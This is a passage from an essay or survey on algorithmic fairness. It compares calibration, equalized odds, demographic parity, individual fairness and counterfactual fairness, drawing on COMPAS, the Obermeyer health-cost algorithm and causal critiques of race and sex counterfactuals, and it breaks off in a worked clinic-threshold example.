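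Hu's reply shows a weakness in any criterion that uses only averages. If the base rates were 50% in group A and 30% in group B, an algorithm could satisfy base rate tracking by giving a score of 1 to a random 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and 0 to everyone else. Base rate tracking can therefore be at most one of several requirements.

Base rate tracking also conflicts with equal error rates. Stewart and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet both only in trivial cases. The earlier proof about average scores used calibration only to establish that the groups' average scores differ by as much as their base rates. Base rate tracking requires the same difference, so the rest of the proof still applies.

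According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, COMPAS fails this test too, because its average scores deviate from the groups' actual rates of reoffending. It can fail this test and still pass the looser version of calibration that its defenders checked.

### One person, many groups

Defenders of calibration often say that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whoever receives it. Hu argues that it doesn't, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. In her example, an algorithm gives a score of 8 to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows the share of each group that has the outcome.

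| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race, since 80% of Black people and 80% of white people with a score of 8 have the outcome. It is also calibrated by age, but not by sex, since 92.5% of men with a score of 8 have the outcome, compared with 67.5% of women.

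Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a score of 8. Her risk is 80% if a judge groups her with white people or with 20-year-olds, 67.5% if he groups her with women, and 70% if he groups her with 20-year-old white women. To interpret her score, the judge has to know which group is the right one for her. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has troubled probability theorists since John Venn in the nineteenth century.

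Calibrating the score for more groups reduces the problem but can't remove it. A predictor that makes mistakes is not calibrated for the group of people it is wrong about, so only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Hu adds that if someone found the right group for each person, they could read the person's risk directly from that group's record and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score.

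A defender of calibration could instead make a claim only about groups, that a score of 8 carries the same risk for the average woman as for the average man. Hu thinks this matters much less, because courts sentence particular people. Hedden takes a position in between, that miscalibration is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. Hu answers that an algorithm combining many features does not treat Emily primarily as a woman, and that no statistic about its results can show that her sex is the reason her score is wrong.

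Hu's objection refutes the slogan, but there is still a good reason to check calibration. A judge who treats every 8 in the table alike will overestimate the risk of women relative to men, and that is worth correcting whatever Emily's true risk is. Hu accepts that calibration may still be useful for uncovering other kinds of unfairness. Her objection does not favor error rates over calibration, since she extends it to every group statistic that is said to guarantee fairness to individuals.

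### What the coins leave out

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, object that Hedden's example involves an unusual kind of prediction. Tossing a coin thousands of times establishes its chance of landing heads. A tool like COMPAS relies on how similar people behaved, because nobody can release the same defendant thousands of times.

Viganò and colleagues argue that judging someone by other people's records conflicts with that person's right to be treated as an individual. The right can be outweighed, but a practice that conflicts with it may have to meet further conditions to be fair, possibly including equalized odds. They compare Hedden's argument to the discovery that whales of one species can be healthy without being blue. This shows that whales in general need not be blue to be healthy, but whales of another species might still need to be.

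The logic is sound, but Hedden answers this particular distinction with a second version of his case. He replaces the coins with real behaviour, such as reoffending, and allows any calibrated algorithm, including one built from other people's records. He again assigns people to rooms at random. Error rates may differ between rooms, but nobody is treated unfairly because of their room.

The rooms are the weaker part of the example. Only chance put the clear cases in one room and the close calls in the other, and with thousands of people in each, random sorting would make the differences almost disappear. A large gap in error rates between Black and white defendants is not due to chance, and its cause may be an injustice. Hedden grants that race, unlike a room, has been the basis of oppression and affects how people live. He replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion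 is not necessary for fairness. That reply works against the claim that error rates must be equal between any two groups, but not against a narrower claim about groups with a history of oppression, because the groups in his example have no such history.

### When unequal meaning does harm

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, reject the search for one criterion that applies everywhere. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination and use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination. Roughly, a person discriminates by treating someone worse than another because they belong to a socially important group. Acts of this kind must also leave members of the group worse off, unless the person discriminating is hostile to the group or believes its members are inferior. Whether miscalibration is unfair therefore depends largely on whether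 it leaves a group worse off.

When a recommendation system's scores are less reliable for one group, members of that group can fare worse. Suppose a website tells students they have a 70% chance of completing a course. If that figure is right for men but the real chance for women is 50%, women who rely on it will waste more time and money.

In Loi and Heitz's second case, a decision-maker uses scores that are not calibrated between groups, but error rates are equal and neither group is worse off. Loi and Heitz conclude that an example in which fairness requires calibration does not show whether fairness requires it in other cases, and that the same applies to examples about error rates.

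Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, makes a similar point about hiring. Suppose an interviewer passes 80% of suitable candidates and 20% of unsuitable ones in every group. If 50 of 100 candidates in one group are suitable, she passes 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable, so 80% of those who pass are suitable. If only 20 of 100 in another group are suitable, she passes 16 suitable and 16 unsuitable, so only 50% of those who pass are suitable. A pass is weaker evidence of suitability in the second group, but few people would call the interviewer biased. Lippert-Rasmussen sees no reason to judge an algorithm differently.

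An employer who knows these figures might demand more from candidates in the second group who pass. This is the danger raised by Hedden's argument, but it comes from how the employer uses the result, and an employer who ignores group membership avoids it.

### The balance of errors

The case for calibration is mainly about what to believe. Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that this makes calibration a poor measure of fairness, which usually concerns how people act. She looks instead at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, since choosing a threshold means trading one error against the other. If a court wrongly detains three people in one group for every one it wrongly releases, but only one in another group, it may regard wrongful detention as less serious for the first group.

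Hellman argues that unequal ratios provide important reasons to suspect unfairness but are "not constitutive of unfairness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Babic and Johnson King reach a similar position from the idea that a decision-maker should care equally about every group. They too treat a difference in the ratio as evidence of unfairness that further facts could overturn.

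COMPAS gives grounds for suspicion by this measure. On ProPublica's counts, it wrongly rated about 151 Black defendants as higher risk for every 100 it wrongly rated as Low. The figure for white defendants was about 76. (The surplus reoffenders that Barenstein found in the data inflate the false negatives, so both figures are probably too low.)

Differences in base rates do not by themselves force the ratios apart. Dividing the number of false positives by the number of false negatives gives:

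FP/FN = (1 − FNR)/FNR × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Because the base rate does not appear in this formula, two groups with the same false negative rate and the same positive predictive value must have the same ratio, however much their base rates differ. For COMPAS, the positive predictive values were close, and the gap in the ratios came mostly from the lower false negative rate for Black defendants. The gap doesn't prove that anyone cared less about Black defendants, because a tool tends to miss fewer of the people who reoffend in a group when many of its members score well above a common threshold.

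The formula also shows that different measures of error can lead to different conclusions. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, the ratio of false positives to false negatives is 1 to 1 in both groups, so Hellman's measure gives no reason to suspect unfairness, although the false positive rates differ. The repair that satisfied equalized odds left group A with 64 false positives and 150 false negatives, which made the two groups' ratios unequal.

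| Measure | Group A before repair | Group A after repair | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Number of false positives per false negative | 1 | 0.43 | 1 |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The last row matters because Hedden reads Hellman's measure as the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, whereas her own summary describes a ratio of false positives to false negatives. The original algorithm looks even-handed and the repaired one suspicious if we compare counts of errors, but the opposite is true if we compare rates. When base rates differ and the algorithm makes both kinds of error, the two ratios can't both be equal across groups.

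The coin example shows that either ratio can mislead. The algorithm makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B, but this difference doesn't reflect less concern for either room. The example doesn't refute Hellman or Babic and Johnson King, who claim only that the ratio is evidence. Hedden also allows that violating one of the criteria he rejects may be evidence of unfairness, and that the strength of this evidence depends on the base rates and on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

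### Evidence that people cannot supply

Another argument for equal error rates concerns people who would qualify but can't show it. Suppose a lender considers 100 applicants from each of two groups, and in each group 50 would repay. Everyone in the first group has a credit history, and the lender gives 50 of them a score of 0.9 and the other 50 a score of 0.1. In the second group, only 20 people have a credit history, and the lender gives ten of them 0.9 and the other ten 0.1. The other 80 have none, so each gets 0.5.

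These scores are calibrated in both groups, but with a threshold of 0.6, the lender approves 90% of the people who would repay in the first group (45 of 50) and only 18% in the second (9 of 50).

As in Hedden's rooms, one group contains clear cases and the other close calls. But nothing more could be known about the coins before they landed, whereas the 80 applicants may have paid their rent on time for years without leaving a record that the lender uses. In *Equalized odds is a requirement of algorithmic fairness* (2023), David Gray Grant defends a version of equalized odds on similar grounds, arguing that a procedure can be unfair to disadvantaged people by relying on evidence they cannot supply.

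However, requiring equal error rates does not provide the missing evidence. To give creditworthy people in the second group the same 90% chance of approval, the lender would have to approve 72 of the 80 applicants without records, half of whom would default. It would then lend to 74% of the people in the second group who would default, compared with 10% in the first. This would still violate equalized odds, which the lender could satisfy only by getting better information about the second group or making worse decisions about the first.

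Lazar and Stone make this distinction in their account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also summarises. They argue that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones and someone could improve its accuracy for the disadvantaged without making predictions for the advantaged unreasonably worse. If the lender could collect rent records at little cost but doesn't, it is unfair to the 80 applicants. If no such records exist, their account does not require the lender to treat the first group worse for the sake of equality.

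Their account also gives a reason to pay special attention to disadvantaged groups. When a model works badly for a group because of past injustice, people who adopt the model reinforce that injustice. This reason does not apply to an advantaged group for which a model happens to work badly, or to a room full of coins labelled close to 0.5. This argument withstands Hedden's example best of the arguments for attending to errors, but it supports improving predictions for a wronged group rather than equalizing error rates in general.

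### Attempts at a reconciliation

Fabian Beigang's *Reconciling Algorithmic Fairness Criteria* (2023) proposes keeping both kinds of criterion but changing which people they compare. An auditor first matches people from different groups who are alike in the respects relevant to the prediction, then checks error rates and predictive parity among them. Matching removes the difference in base rates that caused the conflict.

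Matching works in the example of the two course sections if students with the same score are alike in every relevant respect. The auditor takes 40 students scoring 0.8 and 30 scoring 0.2 from each section. In each matched group, 80% of the flagged students fail, and eight of the 32 students who pass were flagged. The false positive rate is therefore 25% in both groups, instead of 10% in one and 40% in the other.

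The objection is that someone has to decide which respects are relevant, and that decision reopens the dispute. If the auditor matches defendants on prior arrests, the comparison leaves out any effect of heavier policing on those arrests. An algorithm can then pass both tests while wrongly flagging a larger share of all Black defendants. Matching on arrests also gives a result close to what Hedden and Long wanted, because the test then mostly checks whether the algorithm treats people with the same evidence alike. If the auditor doesn't match on arrests, base rates may still differ after matching, in which case the criteria conflict again.

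Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration instead. Every calibrated score meets their criterion, Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equalized odds in nontrivial cases. When base rates differ, a score that meets both Spanning and equalized odds must sometimes correspond to different risks in different groups, which is what Hedden originally objected to.

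### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement comes from judging different things. Hedden asks whether a prediction is fair, apart from anything people do with it. He compares changing an algorithm to help a disadvantaged group with exempting poorer drivers from a congestion charge. A government could keep the charge simple and cut poorer people's income tax instead, and a court could likewise keep a calibrated score and change how the score is used. He mentions the option of setting different thresholds for different groups. So Hedden could support the same court policy as someone who wants equal error rates, while denying that the score itself was unfair. The method of Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar suits this separation of the score from its use, because it combines calibrated scores with decisions that have equal error rates across groups.

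The division is harder to maintain when the designer controls only the algorithm. Hedden acknowledges that a company selling risk scores can't reform sentencing or taxation, and that there may then be good reason to modify a fair algorithm or stop using it. He also doubts that fairness concerns only action, because a belief can be objectionable in itself. In 1995 the Black historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club when a woman mistook him for a member of staff and asked him to fetch her coat. Philosophers discuss her assumption as a belief drawn from base rates that wrongs someone. The example is hard to reconcile with a defence of calibration, since a belief that follows accurate base rates is calibrated.

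The sides also differ on whether a group's history matters. In Hedden's test, groups defined by room can refute a criterion just as well as groups defined by race. Lazar and Stone think history matters, so the same gap in accuracy can be unfair to one group and acceptable for another. Eva uses history only to choose the groups across which base rate tracking must hold. Calculations from scores and outcomes cannot settle this disagreement, because groups with different histories could have the same scores and outcomes.

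Writers on fairness agree more about how to use the measures than about what fairness is. Hedden, Long, Hellman, and Babic and Johnson King all accept that unequal errors can be a reason to investigate. Grant and Eva go further and treat a criterion as a requirement, as Hedden perhaps does with calibration. The more cautious position, that unequal errors can justify investigation, has better support. When Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, they noted that a fair procedure and an unfair one can produce identical scores and outcomes, in which case no measure calculated from these alone can distinguish the two.

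An investigator who finds a gap can check whether officials used different thresholds, whether there was less information on record for one group, or whether one group had more borderline cases. The recorded outcome may also be wrong more often for one group than another. All the measures in this dispute treat the recorded outcome as correct, so a score could satisfy any of them by accurately predicting biased arrests.

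## Definitions that do not take the recorded outcome as given

When officials record an outcome less completely for one group than for another, calibration and error rates calculated from those records are biased too, and predicting the recorded outcome more accurately does not remove the bias.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups leave prison, and 400 in each group commit another crime. Police watch the first group more closely and arrest 80% of its reoffenders, compared with 50% in the second. They arrest nobody by mistake. An algorithm then predicts every arrest correctly.

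| | Closely watched group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| Rearrested (all flagged in advance) | 320 | 200 |
| False positive and false negative rates, judged by arrests | 0% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value, judged by arrests | 100% | 100% |
| Share of actual reoffenders flagged | 80% | 50% |

When fairness is measured against arrests, the algorithm satisfies calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds together. The impossibility theorems allow this because the algorithm predicts arrests without error. But a reoffender in the closely watched group is 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a reoffender in the other group, and an auditor with only the arrest records could not discover this.

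### A health algorithm that predicted cost

The same thing happened in American health care, where patients who are flagged get help. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the outcome it predicted, as well as the patients' later health.

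Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race. Its makers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, assuming that costly patients are the ones who need help.

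The score was close to calibrated as a prediction of cost but was a poor measure of health. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The score could predict cost well and still understate Black patients' health needs because they cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, and distrust between patients and doctors.

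They then simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A count of chronic conditions is also a recorded outcome, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. That would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which do not depend on a diagnosis, also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

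Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome to be predicted. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
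| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models found expensive and sick patients reasonably well, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which one to use. But the choice of model almost doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Doctors, who made most of the final decisions, corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with similar scores.

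After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried predicting a combination of cost and health, without changing the rest of the model. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build on the change in a later version of the product. The 84% reduction was calculated from scores on existing data, so it does not measure how many additional sick patients received care.

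### Two beliefs about the data

Obermeyer and colleagues could replace a bad outcome with a better one because they had medical records. Often nobody has a better measure, and a designer has to assume something about the one available. The computer scientists Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian argue that the choice between fairness definitions rests on this assumption. A university may want to admit students with grit and potential, but it can observe only answers to a questionnaire and, later, grades. They describe two beliefs about the step from the quality to the measurement:

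- "What you see is what you get": the data keep people in their true positions relative to one another.
- "We're all equal": the groups are essentially alike in what matters, so any gap between them in the data comes from skewed measurement.

The first belief supports individual fairness, which relies on measured similarities between people. It also supports calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds, which all treat the recorded outcome as correct. The second supports demographic parity, since groups that are truly alike should have the same selection rates. Friedler and colleagues show that no method can guarantee fairness under both beliefs. Equalising selection rates treats similar individuals differently if the data are accurate, while treating people according to their measured similarity carries any skew in the data into the decisions.

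The second belief also removes the conflict between calibration and equal error rates, because groups that are truly alike have equal base rates. This has limited use because the designer would have to check both criteria against the true outcome, which is unavailable.

The recorded data alone cannot show which belief is right. In the policing example, both groups reoffended equally often, but the police caught a different share of the reoffenders in each. If 400 people in one group and 250 in the other had reoffended, and the police had caught 80% of them in both groups, the arrest records would have been the same. A second measurement can help, as the laboratory results did in the health study, but someone has to decide how far to trust it.

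Even perfect measurement might not settle the disagreement, because the second belief has a moral version. In this version, the groups may really differ, but the differences come from circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of their schools, and should not affect the decision. Someone who holds this view could accept the data as accurate and still want equal selection rates.

The two beliefs also leave out a common case, in which the data are skewed and the groups differ. In the health study, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions and white patients 1.2. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically identified, so the algorithm already selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Demographic parity would have lowered their share of those identified to about 12%, whereas selection by need would have raised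 it to 46.5%. A designer who finds that the data are skewed therefore still has to determine the direction and size of the skew.

### Demographic parity

The case for demographic parity is strongest where the recorded outcome is doubtful and there is good reason to think the groups are alike in what matters. Demographic parity needs no outcome data, so biased arrests or appraisals cannot distort the test. A lender that leaves race out of its model may also bring it back through proxies such as postcodes, and the test will detect any resulting difference in selection rates. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, grant these advantages and add that, under parity, an observer learns nothing about a person's group from the decision. They nonetheless reject parity as a general definition.

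Dwork and colleagues object mainly that equal selection rates allow careless selection, a problem Hardt and colleagues later described in lending. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to a firm, and 30 in each group would do the job well. The firm hires the 20 best from the first group and 20 at random from the second. The selection rates are equal, but all 20 hires from the first group do well and only about six from the second do. Dwork and colleagues warn that a hostile employer could do this deliberately to "justify" future discrimination. It can also happen through neglect. They cite a report that some firms whose hiring is audited interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

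Careless selection also makes this firm's records misleading. A model trained on them would learn that people from the second group perform worse, although the applicants from both groups were equally good.

The objection shows that equal selection rates are not enough for fairness, but it does not settle whether they should be one requirement among several. An employer could rank each group separately and take the same percentage from the top of each. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, similarly proposes the goal of preserving the order of individuals within each protected group. This works if the data are skewed between groups but still rank people correctly within them. It does not help people whose records are the least complete in their group.

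### Individual fairness

Dwork and colleagues' own definition, individual fairness, requires that two people's treatment differ by no more than the people themselves do. An algorithm M gives each person x a set of probabilities M(x), such as a 60% chance of approval and a 40% chance of refusal. A measure d(x, y) states how different two people are for the task at hand, from 0 to 1. For every pair of people:

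D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D is the difference between the two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, it is the difference between the two people's chances. If two borrowers are 0.1 apart and one has a 60% chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 50% and 70%.

This rules out an ordinary threshold. If 11 applicants are lined up 0.1 apart and a lender approves only the top six, the sixth and seventh get opposite decisions although they differ by only 0.1. The lender could comply by raising the chance of approval in steps of ten percentage points, from 0% for the weakest applicant to 100% for the strongest. Applicants near the middle would then face a lottery, which some of them might find less fair than a cut-off.

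The condition sets only an upper limit on differences, so a lender could also meet it by giving everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose whichever permitted rule best serves its own aims. Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, follow Aristotle in requiring unequal treatment for unequals as well as equal treatment for equals.

If the measure d reflects ability, individual fairness prevents the careless hiring described above, because the firm could not treat a strong candidate from the second group like a weak one. But it does not guarantee equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in selection rates it allows equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing off their members.

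In one example, a lender shows a good offer to people with high credit scores and a worse one to people with low scores. A minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low scores, compared with 10% of the majority. If people with high and low scores count as completely different, the lender is allowed to show the good offer to 90% of the majority and only 10% of the minority. A hostile lender could replace the worse offer with an insulting one, which would drive away most of the minority but only a small share of the majority.

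For such cases, Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise they call fair affirmative action. The lender must meet demographic parity and treat similar people similarly within each group, but between groups it need only keep departures from individual fairness small.

This approach depends on who supplies the measure of similarity, which has to cover 499,500 pairs for 1,000 applicants. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to the measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They expect that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and they want it to be public and open to revision. Later work mostly relies on human judgement to address the problem. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) takes the measure as given and accepts that difficult cases may need human input. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance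 of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions Ilvento's alternative, which uses a human arbiter.

Bothmann and colleagues argue that judging two people equal is always a normative decision, since no two people are alike in every way. They think their approach is easier to apply because it asks only three questions: what makes people equal for this task, which characteristics to protect, and how treatment should depend on what makes people equal. Rating each person once is less work than comparing every pair. But the first question is the one Dwork and colleagues could not answer for everyone, and a wrong answer has the same effect in both approaches. A hospital that measured similarity by predicted cost would count a Black patient as similar to a healthier white patient, and would then have to treat them alike.

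### Counterfactual fairness

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) use a causal model to work out what else would change if a person's race or sex had been different. The model lists the relevant facts about people and shows which ones influence which.

Their simplest example is car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. People of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. With an arrow for each influence, the diagram is:

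race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

The insurer sees race and the car but not aggressiveness. To put numbers on this, suppose each driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if they belong to that race. The comparison for a driver of that race with a taste of 3 takes three steps:

1. Infer the hidden facts about the driver. Their aggressiveness must be 3 − 1 = 2.
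2. Change their race in the model and keep those hidden facts the same.
3. Recalculate everything that race influences. Their taste for red falls to 2.

An insurer that charges $100 for each point of taste for red would charge this driver $300, but only $200 if they were of another race. Its prices are therefore counterfactually unfair even though it never looks at race. An insurer that does use race can subtract the extra point and charge for aggressiveness alone, which gives $200 whichever race the driver belongs to. In general, writing A for the characteristic, X for the other observed facts, U for the hidden ones and Ŷ for the prediction, the definition requires:

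P(Ŷ = y if A were a, given X = x and A = a) = P(Ŷ = y if A were a′, given X = x and A = a)

The third step is easy to omit. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the definition as changing race or gender while all other attributes stay constant. Under that description, the first insurer would pass, because the driver would still have the red car.

Counterfactual fairness departs further from the recorded outcome than individual fairness does. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire people of one race, some of whom then default on loans because they have no job. A lender that predicted every default perfectly would satisfy equalized odds but fail counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it, because some of those borrowers would have repaid had their race been different. The surest way to satisfy their definition is to base predictions only on facts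 that the protected characteristic does not influence.

Such facts are hard to find. When Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year grades for 21,790 American law students from entrance test scores and earlier grades, they assumed that race and sex influenced every one of these figures, which left no observed fact to use. Instead they inferred a hidden quality, which they called knowledge, and predicted from that. The typical error was 0.929, about 6% higher than the 0.873 they got with all the data. A second version with stronger assumptions had an error of 0.918. These figures may overstate the loss of accuracy, because they measure error against first-year grades that Kusner and colleagues consider biased.

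No data can fully confirm the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and they call the untestable parts conjectures. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must choose which alternative worlds to consider. In the law school model, Kusner and colleagues gave knowledge the same distribution in every group, which amounts to assuming that "we're all equal".

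This also explains why counterfactual fairness can closely resemble demographic parity. If the hidden facts have the same distribution in every group and the prediction depends only on them, the predictions also have the same distribution in every group. Rosenblatt concludes that the two definitions are "basically equivalent", and reports that two simple methods outperformed three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence.

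The example of the careless firm suggests that the rejection is right in at least one direction, and that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. The firm hired equal shares of both groups, but a strong applicant from the second group would have had a much better chance in the first. Rosenblatt claims that anyone can easily modify an algorithm with demographic parity to make it counterfactually fair, which is weaker than claiming that the two definitions always agree.

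Bothmann and colleagues apply the causal idea to the data themselves. They imagine a world in which protected characteristics have no effects, adjust the real data to approximate that world, and then train and test models on the adjusted data. In the COMPAS case, this means removing the effects of ethnicity on prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and reoffending. This method also begins with a moral choice, because society must first decide which effects it takes responsibility for.

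### What it means to change someone's race or sex

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the causal diagrams themselves. Their main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as two routes from sex to admission, one direct and one through the choice of department. He looks for discrimination by holding the department fixed and measuring the remaining effect of sex on admission.

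This works only if each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one can change without affecting the others, an assumption called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it fails for sex, which they compare to being Catholic. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection are part of what makes someone a Catholic, rather than effects of a separate trait. If every Catholic went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. In their view, sex as a social status likewise consists partly of patterns such as more men than women applying to study mathematics.

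They support this with the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but society attaches no meaning to earlobes, so this is not the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent. Rejecting women is that kind of wrong because of what being a woman means in society. A diagram that leaves out those meanings to isolate a "direct effect of sex" therefore leaves out what made the act discriminatory. They propose diagramming what a social category consists of before anyone argues about which treatment of it is fair.

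The objection applies most directly to methods that change sex and hold everything else fixed. Kusner and colleagues let the consequences change too, but they still need a trait that comes before its consequences, and hidden facts about the person that would stay the same if the trait changed. They answer that changing someone's race in a model is shorthand for many specific changes, some of which experimenters can make, such as altering the name on a job application. Kohler-Hausmann (2018) had already argued in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* that the mistake is about what race is, so practical limits on changing it are irrelevant.

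Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies to that earlier article. He agrees that race may be a social construct but denies that this prevents causal tests. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, sent employers similar résumés under stereotypically Black or white names, and the names affected who got a call back. They changed a signal of race, not anyone's race. They checked beforehand that people recognised the signal, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that are more common among Black Americans but that people did not recognise as Black.

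Weinberger argues against Kohler-Hausmann using one of her own examples, an imaginary society in which commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear purple capes. He says that putting a cape on a commoner does not explain why Royals have their status, but is a good test of whether people on the pavement treat Royals differently. He also warns that without such a test, a court could not tell an employer who rejects someone for their race from one who simply dislikes them.

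Weinberger concedes that the method has limits. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a woman playing Trump and a man playing Clinton, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton, partly because he smiled so much. But people interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so a fair test might have to change the smiling too, and then the jokes, the tone of voice and so on. Weinberger accepts that the causal question loses its clear meaning when there is no obvious end to the list of signals to change.

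This leaves the two sides closer than they first appear. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* restates the critics' case without calling tests of discrimination impossible, arguing that any such test depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires. Weinberger's account supports this, since someone has to decide which signals count and whether an employer may consider qualifications affected by past discrimination.

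His reply defends experiments on particular decisions better than it defends counterfactual fairness. He notes that a hiring experiment does not test whether a candidate would have got the job had she lived her whole life as a member of another race. Kusner and colleagues' definition comes close to requiring that comparison, since it recalculates grades, test scores or arrests that built up over years. When an algorithm makes the decision, the narrower experiment may also miss effects of race. Changing the race on a patient's file would not have altered the health algorithm's score, because race was not an input. To show that the patient would have scored differently as a white person, an auditor would need a causal model of how race had affected the patient's care.

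## The case for judging decisions by their consequences

The definitions so far all compare how an algorithm treats different groups or individuals. Others argue that designers should judge decisions by their effects on people, and that parity between groups is the wrong target. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) made the best-known case for this view in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, which Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded under the same title. They argue that requiring parity often harms the groups its supporters want to protect.

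### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a clinic uses an algorithm to decide which patients to send for a test. Testing a healthy patient does 1 unit of harm, through discomfort and lost time, and missing a patient who has the disease does 1.5. For a patient whose chance of having the disease is r, the average costs are:

- with a test: (1 − r) × 1
- without a test: r × 1.5

At r = 0.5, testing costs 0.5 and not testing costs 0.75, so the clinic should test. At r = 0.3, the costs are 0.7 and 0.45, so it should not. The two costs are equal when 1 − r = 1.5r, which gives r = 1/2.5 = 0.4. In general:

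threshold = cost of a wrong flag / (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a missed case)

The risk threshold for acting depends only on the ratio of the benefit to the harm. If early treatment of diabetes does 50 times as much good as the test does harm, a clinic should test anyone with at least a 2% risk. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm, a court should detain defendants who have at least a 50% chance of committing one.

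Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and, in most cases, applying one threshold to everyone. Two equally risky people then get the same decision, whatever their group. If each type of error is equally harmful no matter whom it affects, and there are enough places, no other rule results in less total harm.

### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

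Now suppose the clinic applies its threshold of 0.4 to two groups of 1,000 patients, and its risk estimates are accurate.

| Risk of disease | Patients in group A | Patients in group B | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 670 | 800 | No |
| 30% | 0 | 50 | No |
| 50% | 90 | 0 | Yes |
| 70% | 240 | 150 | Yes |

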